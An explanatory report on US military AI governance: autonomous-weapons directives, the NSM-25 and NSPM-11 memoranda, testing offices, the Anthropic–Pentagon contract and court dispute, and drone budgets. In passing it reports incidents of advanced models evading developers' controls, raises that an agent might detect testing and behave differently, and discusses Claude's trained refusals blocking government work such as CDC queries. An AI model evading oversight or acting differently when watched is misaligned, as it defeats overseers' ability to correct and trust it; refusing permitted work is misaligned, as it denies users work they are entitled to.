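The Pentagon classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous based on how it intends to use the weapon, not on everything the weapon could do. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis published by Just Security in 2026, cites the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in practice an operator has made the final decision to attack. A weapon can therefore have a dangerous capability that the senior officials never review, as long as nobody plans to use it. Commanders are not allowed to start using that capability without the officials' approval.

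The categories can also become hard to tell apart during an operation. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for the individual tanks, it's unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review should still be tested.

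### What the tests must show

At the development stage, the senior officials mostly examine designs and plans. They check that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended, and to stop or ask for instructions if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that there is an adequate test plan and a preliminary legal review.

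Before the officials can approve the weapon for service, testers must have assessed its performance and reliability in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off. The legal review must be complete, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in data, surroundings or use that could cause failures.

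The directive requires testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they are procured. The tests must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Engineers must also check that software changes made after the first operational tests haven't degraded critical safety features.

The directive defines "minimizing" failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly doesn't require the lowest possible risk. Officials decide what is acceptable, and the directive sets no numerical limit.

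### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the United States told the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

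The requirement affects the design of the weapon, the training of its operators and the commander's decision to use it. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander could satisfy it by deciding where an autonomous weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target, and then letting the weapon choose among those targets. The right level of judgment may be higher in a city than on the open sea, but the directive doesn't specify how much higher.

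The directive also doesn't ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office at the time, said the 2023 revision was meant to clarify the existing policy, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). Just Security interprets the policy to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons in the field, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said so. The text doesn't settle the question, since its rules would allow three officials to approve such a weapon.

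### Hacking, persuasion and targeting software

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it would require senior review for a drone that chose which trucks to attack, but not for an AI agent that chose which foreign computers to attack. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, such as persuasion tools.

Targeting software is harder to classify. If a drone's own software finds and ranks targets, the directive covers it as part of the weapon. But a program at headquarters might recommend targets to an officer, who then orders a strike by an aircraft with no AI on board. The aircraft isn't autonomous, and the program may not count as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system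 in its own right. Just Security also finds it unclear how to classify AI agents that plan military operations.

Agencies may still test their hacking tools. An agency that wants to enter a foreign network secretly has good reason to check that its tool works and won't spread beyond the target. But the directive doesn't require these checks, and outsiders have little way of finding out whether they happened.

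### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

For about a year and a half, federal policy partly filled some of these gaps. President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25, in October 2024. Its full title, as recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, covers both using AI for national security and fostering its "safety, security, and trustworthiness". A separate framework for the agencies' own AI prohibited some uses, required extra scrutiny for "high-impact" ones, and set minimum practices for managing their risks.

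The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and removing human control from presidential decisions to use nuclear weapons. High-impact uses included identifying people for military action from biometric data alone, and deploying malicious software that could rewrite itself or spread without human oversight. The framework therefore covered autonomous hacking, which Directive 3000.09 excludes.

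Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh its benefits and risks and test the system in realistic conditions. An office that hadn't helped develop the system had to evaluate it, but that office could belong to the same agency, so the evaluation was not necessarily external. The agency then had to train operators, keep human oversight and monitor performance. Agencies could obtain waivers.

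### What replaced it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires national security agencies to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it follows the law. It calls for "rigorous" testing and bars suppliers from disabling or changing an AI system without government approval.

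The memorandum's definitions indicate what the tests should cover. Reliability means performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to perform when conditions change. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor the system and correct it. The last two are close to the civilian concern about losing control of a model. None of the four covers how much damage a system could do if it worked as intended.

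The memorandum left most of the detail to later documents. A revised Directive 3000.09 was due within 90 days, by 3 September, with annual reviews after that. A governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due by the same date. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due within 120 days, by 3 October, along with a joint strategy for managing AI risk.

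The White House wants the governance policy to match the rules for ordinary federal agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules, in an April 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum, require impact assessments, testing before use and human oversight for high-impact AI. Copying them would restore many of the minimum practices that the rescission removed, but the White House's wording leaves room to omit them.

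By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not published a revision to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its autonomy directive. The governance policy and the testing methods don't appear to be public either. The annex was always going to be secret and the testing methods may be too, so their absence doesn't prove that agencies missed their deadlines. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of changes to the directive, so they may know of a revision that hasn't been made public.

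Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum was signed. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up deployment, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Without the revised text, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether it does any of these.

### Looser rules or a more cautious policy?

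In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects most to the loss of concrete rules. It argues that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also criticises the memorandum's repeated references to American citizens, because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens too.

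The White House's *Fact Sheet* responds that the old memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It says that faster access to the best commercial models will protect American troops, and that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. Officials can point to the assurance pillar as evidence that testing is still required. But the fact sheet doesn't identify which of the old framework's testing requirements were ideological, or explain why buying from several suppliers required removing them.

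Michael Klare (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, published in the journal of the Arms Control Association, a group that supports limits on weapons. He sees NSPM-11 and the executive order of the same week as a retreat from the administration's earlier hands-off approach, citing the testing requirement and the ban on unlawful surveillance. He attributes the change partly to incidents in which advanced models evaded their developers' controls.

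EPIC compares NSPM-11 with Biden's 2024 framework, while Klare compares it with Trump's 2025 policies, which sought to remove regulatory barriers. The memorandum can be both looser than Biden's rules and more cautious than Trump's earlier policies. Klare's evidence is fairly thin, however. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and the testing clause doesn't specify which results would keep a system out of use. Whether the change has any practical effect depends on the documents that were due in September and October.

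The change is clearer on hacking. NSM-25's framework publicly identified self-spreading malware as a use that needed extra checks. NSPM-11's public text has no equivalent, although the annex might.

### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon's closest equivalent to an outside evaluator is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the position in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic testing, approves the operational test plans of major programmes, and evaluates whether weapons under its oversight meet those standards.

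In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work beyond what the law required, and that the change would help weapons reach troops faster. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

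The individual services have their own testers, and the cuts didn't repeal any testing requirement. But the service testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons, and the smaller central office has fewer people to check their work. The demand for checks is also likely to grow, because the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

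A separate office oversees "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its programme to make AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, examined the programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. As of February, Pentagon officials had reported 378 uses of AI across the department. That month, the responsible AI office had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete.

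A council for resolving problems with responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the watchdog that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. The shortfall also matters for weapons, because the senior officials must verify that an AI weapon is consistent with the responsible AI programme, and the Pentagon has only partly carried out its plan. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials acknowledged that some AI projects don't closely follow the department's guidelines.

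Hegseth wanted lower costs and faster procurement, and the oversight office had competing work. None of the reasons given for the cuts or delays concerns civilian AI law, so if less testing now takes place on the exempt side, it's hard to describe that as migration.

### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires any party that develops or acquires a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target. For an AI weapon, answering the last question requires test results, because a lawyer can't tell from the design alone how often the software confuses an ambulance with a troop carrier.

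The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews anyway. These reviews can also cover some tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The US Air Force, for example, has long required them for cyber capabilities as well as weapons. The treaty obligation is less likely to cover an intelligence agency's spying tool, which may not be a means of warfare, and it's hard to see how it would apply to most persuasion campaigns.

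A legal review determines whether a state may lawfully use a weapon, not whether it is dangerous. An extremely powerful autonomous hacking tool could pass if forces could confine it to lawful targets. The state reviews its own weapon, and Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the result. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are publicly known to have a regular review procedure.

Frequent software updates also complicate legal review, because an update can change how an AI weapon identifies targets after lawyers have examined it. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, take it as well known that battlefield technology now changes faster than militaries do, and discuss how weapons reviews should adapt. Reviewing every update in full would leave forces with outdated software, but skipping reviews would mean relying on findings about an earlier version.

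Britain is a party to the protocol, and its Ministry of Defence also has a broader AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. It covers defence AI in general, including systems such as office software that an American weapons directive would not cover. It requires major defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. But JSP 936 is ministry policy, not law, and it leaves the ministry to judge its own systems.

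### What each kind of test measures

Military and civilian testers can judge the same test result in opposite ways. Suppose an AI agent breaks into 90 of 100 well-defended test networks. A civilian evaluator would report a dangerous capability and ask what safeguards the developer has. A military cyber unit would probably consider the agent a success and ask only why it failed on the other 10 and whether an enemy could detect it.

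| | Military weapons testing | Civilian frontier testing |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the system perform its mission reliably and lawfully? | Could the model help cause large-scale harm? |
| Meaning of high capability | Usually a success | A reason for stronger safeguards |
| Loss of control | Unintended attacks, failure to stop, enemy interference | Escaping oversight or acting against the developer's instructions |
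| Security | Whether an enemy can disrupt or take over the system | Whether someone can steal the model or bypass its safeguards |
| Testers | Contractors, the services and Pentagon test offices | Mostly developers, with some outside evaluators |
| Readers of the results | Officials, and Congress in part | Developers and regulators, with summaries for the public |

The two approaches overlap most on control. Both include checks for behaviour the designers didn't intend and for whether a person can stop the system. A drone's target-recognition software has no means of copying itself to another computer, so the military tests may be enough. A general-purpose agent connected to military networks might notice that it was being tested and behave differently afterwards. Directive 3000.09 requires analysis of unexpected behaviour but doesn't specify tests for this, and it applies only if the agent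 is part of a weapon.

Military tests can also reveal dangers that a developer's tests would miss, because a developer can't easily test how its model performs with classified data, jammed communications and tired operators. If the Pentagon adopted a model that outside evaluators had already examined, and then tested the complete system in realistic conditions, the deployment could be better understood than most civilian ones.

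Outsiders would have trouble confirming that this had happened. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop in 2023 that it couldn't comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). Congress has since required periodic reports to the defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members can question officials and withhold money. Unless someone makes the reports public, independent researchers can't use them to check the tests.

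## How commercial models enter classified use

The Pentagon runs commercial frontier models on both its classified and unclassified networks. Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented case, because the company sued the government in March 2026 and both sides had to explain how the military got the model and what it could do with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies heavily on declarations from Anthropic that the government didn't dispute.

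### From public release to a classified network

Before a developer can do classified work, the government must approve the company itself. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, the government also authorised Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. In these reviews, officials check whether the company is trustworthy and whether its systems protect the data. The reviews don't change the model, so civilian evaluators' findings about it still apply, but the reviews produce no new information about its dangerous capabilities.

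The customer may then get a different version from the one the public uses. Anthropic protects commercial Claude in three ways: it trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that has only some of these protections.

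In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners until the agency could use the model for its work. Disease and intelligence agencies both have good reasons to ask questions that a developer wouldn't want its model to answer for a stranger.

Civilian tests of what Claude refuses are therefore a poor guide to Claude Gov. Tests of what Claude can do are a better guide if Anthropic made Claude Gov by lightly adjusting a commercial model. But if Anthropic also trained the model for intelligence work, Claude Gov may have abilities that civilian testers never saw. The court's order doesn't describe how Anthropic made Claude Gov.

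Before a new Claude model is used operationally, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it run their own tests. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests. The cloud companies are close to being outside evaluators, since they didn't build the model and won't use it on missions, but they have a commercial interest in its approval. The court mentions security tests and checks on realistic tasks but no tests for dangerous capabilities, so the civilian evaluations may be the only ones that cover those capabilities.

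Once the model is in place, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and can update it only by training a complete replacement. Civilian results for that exact version therefore stay current, but those that depended on Anthropic monitoring its users no longer apply. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. Only the government and its contractors could notice if a soldier or analyst misused the model. This also weakens California's requirement that developers report safety incidents, because they can't report incidents their customers haven't told them about.

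### The two limits Anthropic kept

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic and the Pentagon never disagreed about hacking. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

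The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

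Anthropic justified its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

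The Pentagon's main reason was that commanders answerable to an elected president should decide how to use a weapon or tool within the law, without a supplier holding a veto. It also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop it.

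Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than they appeared. Pentagon policy already requires realistic testing of these weapons, and a model as unreliable as Anthropic described should fail that testing. Surveillance is harder to settle because Anthropic objected that the law itself allows too much, so a promise to obey the law doesn't address its objection.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The California court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

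Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received its formal designation on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

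### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. The older law, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. An American company in a contract dispute fits the 2018 law's definition more easily.

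The California court provisionally blocked the Section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders on 26 March, and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. It found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the statute. The officials' own four-page justification repeatedly cited the company's statements to the press. By the August ruling, the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

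Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

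Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April, its judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered the case, citing the active military conflict. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing government work. Together with the disagreement over the military operation, this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions.

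The two courts were partly describing different things. The California court concentrated on Claude's usage policy, which Anthropic can't enforce technically, and the D.C. Circuit on Claude's refusals, which are part of the model. The Pentagon had an operational reason to worry if the version supplied to the military would refuse the tasks that the contract prohibited. Otherwise, it merely disliked a contract and could have bought from another company. The refusal at the CDC came from the commercial model, so it is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

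The government also argued that Anthropic could secretly build its moral judgments into a future model before delivering it. That is possible in principle, but any other supplier could do the same.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, the September ruling stands, so the Pentagon can keep excluding the company. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

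Two writers for the legal publication Lawfare see some chance for Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest the law was meant for different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

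The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

### The suppliers that replaced Anthropic

The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reports. Work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data platform, had moved months earlier. Michael said that users there liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. His other argument, that the Pentagon should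 never have depended on a single model, is sound whoever was right in the dispute.

OpenAI, Google and xAI appear to have accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused. Hegseth's January order requires the clause in every AI contract, and he told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its deal around the time of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff.

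The permission for "any lawful use" is clearer than the accompanying safeguards, because the government has redacted or withheld the relevant parts of the contracts. If Semafor is right that Google and xAI loosened their models for the government more than OpenAI did, a soldier could get different results depending on the supplier, even under the same clause.

Civilian law played no visible part in this. The Pentagon lost access to one of the leading developers because of its own contract terms, which is the opposite of dangerous capabilities concentrating in exempt deployments.

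### What NSPM-11 does to usage policies

In June, while both cases were pending, Trump signed NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that extends much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. It directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that missions depend on, or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

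The clause covers what a supplier can do, even if it never does it. By Anthropic's account, Claude Gov already complied, because the company couldn't access the model once it was deployed. A usage policy is harder to classify. It doesn't disable anything by itself, but if the contract lets the supplier withdraw the model after a breach, the supplier arguably has the power to prevent use. A trained refusal is even closer to what the clause forbids, because it stops the model from performing a task.

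The clause has a sound security purpose, which is to prevent a supplier, or a hacker who has broken into one, from switching off a system during a battle. But it also removes a safeguard. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a public model can withdraw the model the same day. For a model on a classified network, the developer can only warn the government, which then decides whether to act.

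A second clause requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as operational needs or testing, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text itself is less explicit, since it doesn't mention usage policies, and one refusal during a negotiation might not amount to a repeated pattern. Still, few suppliers will want to risk refusing after what happened to Anthropic.

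Civilian AI laws exclude military use, so companies' usage policies had become one of the few written limits on it from outside the government. They were always a poor substitute for law, because Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon kept to its terms and any competitor could win the work by offering looser ones. The memorandum adds the threat of losing every national security contract, including those held through other firms. A company can still refuse to sell, but the Pentagon can then use another company's model.

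The remaining constraints are the law and the Pentagon's own directives, which its leaders can rewrite. Congress could turn either of Anthropic's limits into a statute, which would bind the military whichever model it bought. Competitors then couldn't win business by offering a model without that limit.

### How far the exempt side lags

In the same memorandum, the White House gave the agencies until 3 October to revise their procurement so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly, "closing the capability gap" with the public. The Pentagon aims to bring in models within 30 days of their public release. There seems to be no published figure for how long a new model takes to reach classified use, but a few related intervals are known.

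| Process | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting Anthropic for a Top Secret clearance | Not public | Not public | 18 months |
| Adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, for unclassified work | Promised "soon" in December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | Almost nine months |
| Replacing Claude in classified systems | 27 February 2026 | About 90% complete on 10 September 2026 | More than six months |
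| Deploying Anthropic's Mythos model at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Announced on 7 April 2026 | News reports from around mid-April 2026 | Probably weeks |

The first three intervals are far longer than 30 days, but they mostly measure how long it takes to bring in a new supplier. Once a company has its clearance and its software connects to the military's systems, a newer version of the same model may follow much faster. Michael's remark about newer versions of ChatGPT on Maven suggests this already happens.

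GenAI.mil is an example of commercial models moving slowly toward classified use. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for up to three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the military's ChatGPT arrived with chat, file handling and customised assistants, and that the Pentagon promised more features over time. The three models on the platform are approved for sensitive unclassified data but not for classified data.

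The official who works far faster with Claude at home also told Vincent that the department shouldn't "oversell where we are in the AI journey". Another official was more enthusiastic, and requires staff to run all their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Two anonymous users are a small sample, and neither was describing classified tools. But the White House ordered agencies to close the gap, so it must have believed there was one.

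Mythos is the exception, and it matters for the forecast, because Anthropic first offered it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity rather than to the public. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. The NSA reportedly began deploying it that April, although its parent department, the Pentagon, had just declared Anthropic a security risk. The reports don't establish whether the NSA used it on classified networks or for attack as well as defence.

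Security agencies sometimes have models that the public lacks. Claude Gov is one example, since the public can't buy a version with its looser limits. Mythos was another, though private companies also got early access to it. Both came from a commercial developer. The public evidence doesn't show that any agency has a general-purpose model stronger than the best that developers have.

An agency could in theory have trained a frontier model in secret, but it would have needed enormous computing power. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a plan to give national security agencies "adequate access to advanced computing resources", including new high-security facilities. That order would be odd if one of them were already training frontier models. This reasoning doesn't rule out a smaller system built only for hacking, which would need much less computing power.

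## What defence budgets show

If dangerous AI capabilities were moving to military users on a large scale, defence budgets should show signs of it. In April 2026, the Pentagon asked the US Congress to raise the budget of one office for drones and autonomy from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. By early December, Congress had approved none of the increase. Most of the money was meant for drones and the training and supplies needed to use them, so even full approval would have been weak evidence about AI models.

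### From request to spending

An American defence budget begins as a request from the president. Congress then passes an authorisation act, which sets policy, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. The authorisation act only "implies a level of funding", according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. The Pentagon commits the money by signing contracts and pays as contractors deliver. Contracts and payments are therefore evidence that somebody is building what officials said they wanted in the request.

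For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $1.15 trillion through ordinary appropriations and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Reconciliation money is a one-off sum that the Pentagon can spend over several years, so counting it all in one year's budget exaggerates the growth. Almost a year after the July 2025 reconciliation act passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the act's defence money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

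Secrecy further skews the published figures. The United States publishes the total of its intelligence budget but not the programmes within it, and spending on hacking tools is more likely to be hidden than spending on drones. Unclassified budget lines can be vague too. About 70 percent of the reconciliation request would go to accounts that serve the whole department, and CSIS notes that the public documents contain little about what those accounts would buy.

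The word "autonomy" is also misleading, because most of what the Pentagon buys under that heading is hardware. Its 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Officials presenting the request assigned about $9.4 billion to uncrewed aircraft and $1.2 billion, or 9 percent, to software that lets different systems work together. A rise in the autonomy budget therefore mostly reflects how many machines the Pentagon wants. The software is still important despite its small share, since one program can control ten drones or ten thousand.

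### Replicator and its successor

The Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to counter China with thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* explains why it stalled. Some of the chosen drones had technical faults, others were unfinished or existed only as concepts, and manufacturers couldn't build them cheaply or quickly enough. Replicator also failed to obtain software that could command large groups of different drones. It had no separate budget line, so officials repeatedly had to move money from other programmes, and Congress grew impatient.

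In late 2025, the Pentagon folded Replicator into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, calls the group a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software for coordinating them, while the armed services run many of the resulting programmes. DAWG focuses on larger, longer-range attack drones suited to the Pacific, according to DroneXL (2026). A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small, cheap drones like those used in Ukraine.

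The group pays more attention to software than Replicator did. Defense One gives the example of Shield AI, which was chosen to put its Hivemind piloting software into a low-cost American attack drone. Software is the part of the group's work most relevant to AI targeting, but the published budget doesn't separate its cost from that of the drones.

### What the $54.6 billion would buy

News reports gave three different totals for the April request, all of them correct:

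- **$53.6 billion** is the part of the group's money that depended on reconciliation. Hurst said it was for autonomy, drone platforms and "contested logistics", which means supplying forces under attack.
- **$54.6 billion** adds the $1 billion that the Pentagon requested for the group in the ordinary budget.
- **$75 billion** is the approximate total for drones and defences against them, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). It includes another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets, as Hurst explained in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

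The $53.6 billion would pay for making and buying drones, training operators, building a drone supply network and protecting more American bases from enemy drones. *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* notes that this sum would rank among the world's ten largest defence budgets, ahead of Ukraine's and Israel's.

The Pentagon labelled all $54.6 billion as research and development, but that doesn't mean all of it would go to laboratories. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said such money can also buy equipment, though typically not a large quantity of one item (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*).

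On paper, the group's budget would grow about 242-fold, partly because it starts from a low base. The group's $225.9 million was less than half of the $500 million the Pentagon had requested for Replicator in fiscal 2025. Measured against that request, the growth would be about 109-fold.

Part of the group's apparent increase also comes from reorganisation. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of drone work, and that the $53.6 billion was for "all unmanned efforts". If so, it is fairer to compare that sum with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for all autonomous systems the year before. On that basis, the request rose by about $40 billion, to four times the earlier figure, and existing work accounts for up to $13 billion of the group's apparent increase, or roughly a quarter.

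That is an upper limit, because the Pentagon hasn't published a list matching the old budget lines to the new ones. "All" also can't be quite right, since officials listed Drone Dominance separately and put the uncrewed fighter escorts in the other $21 billion.

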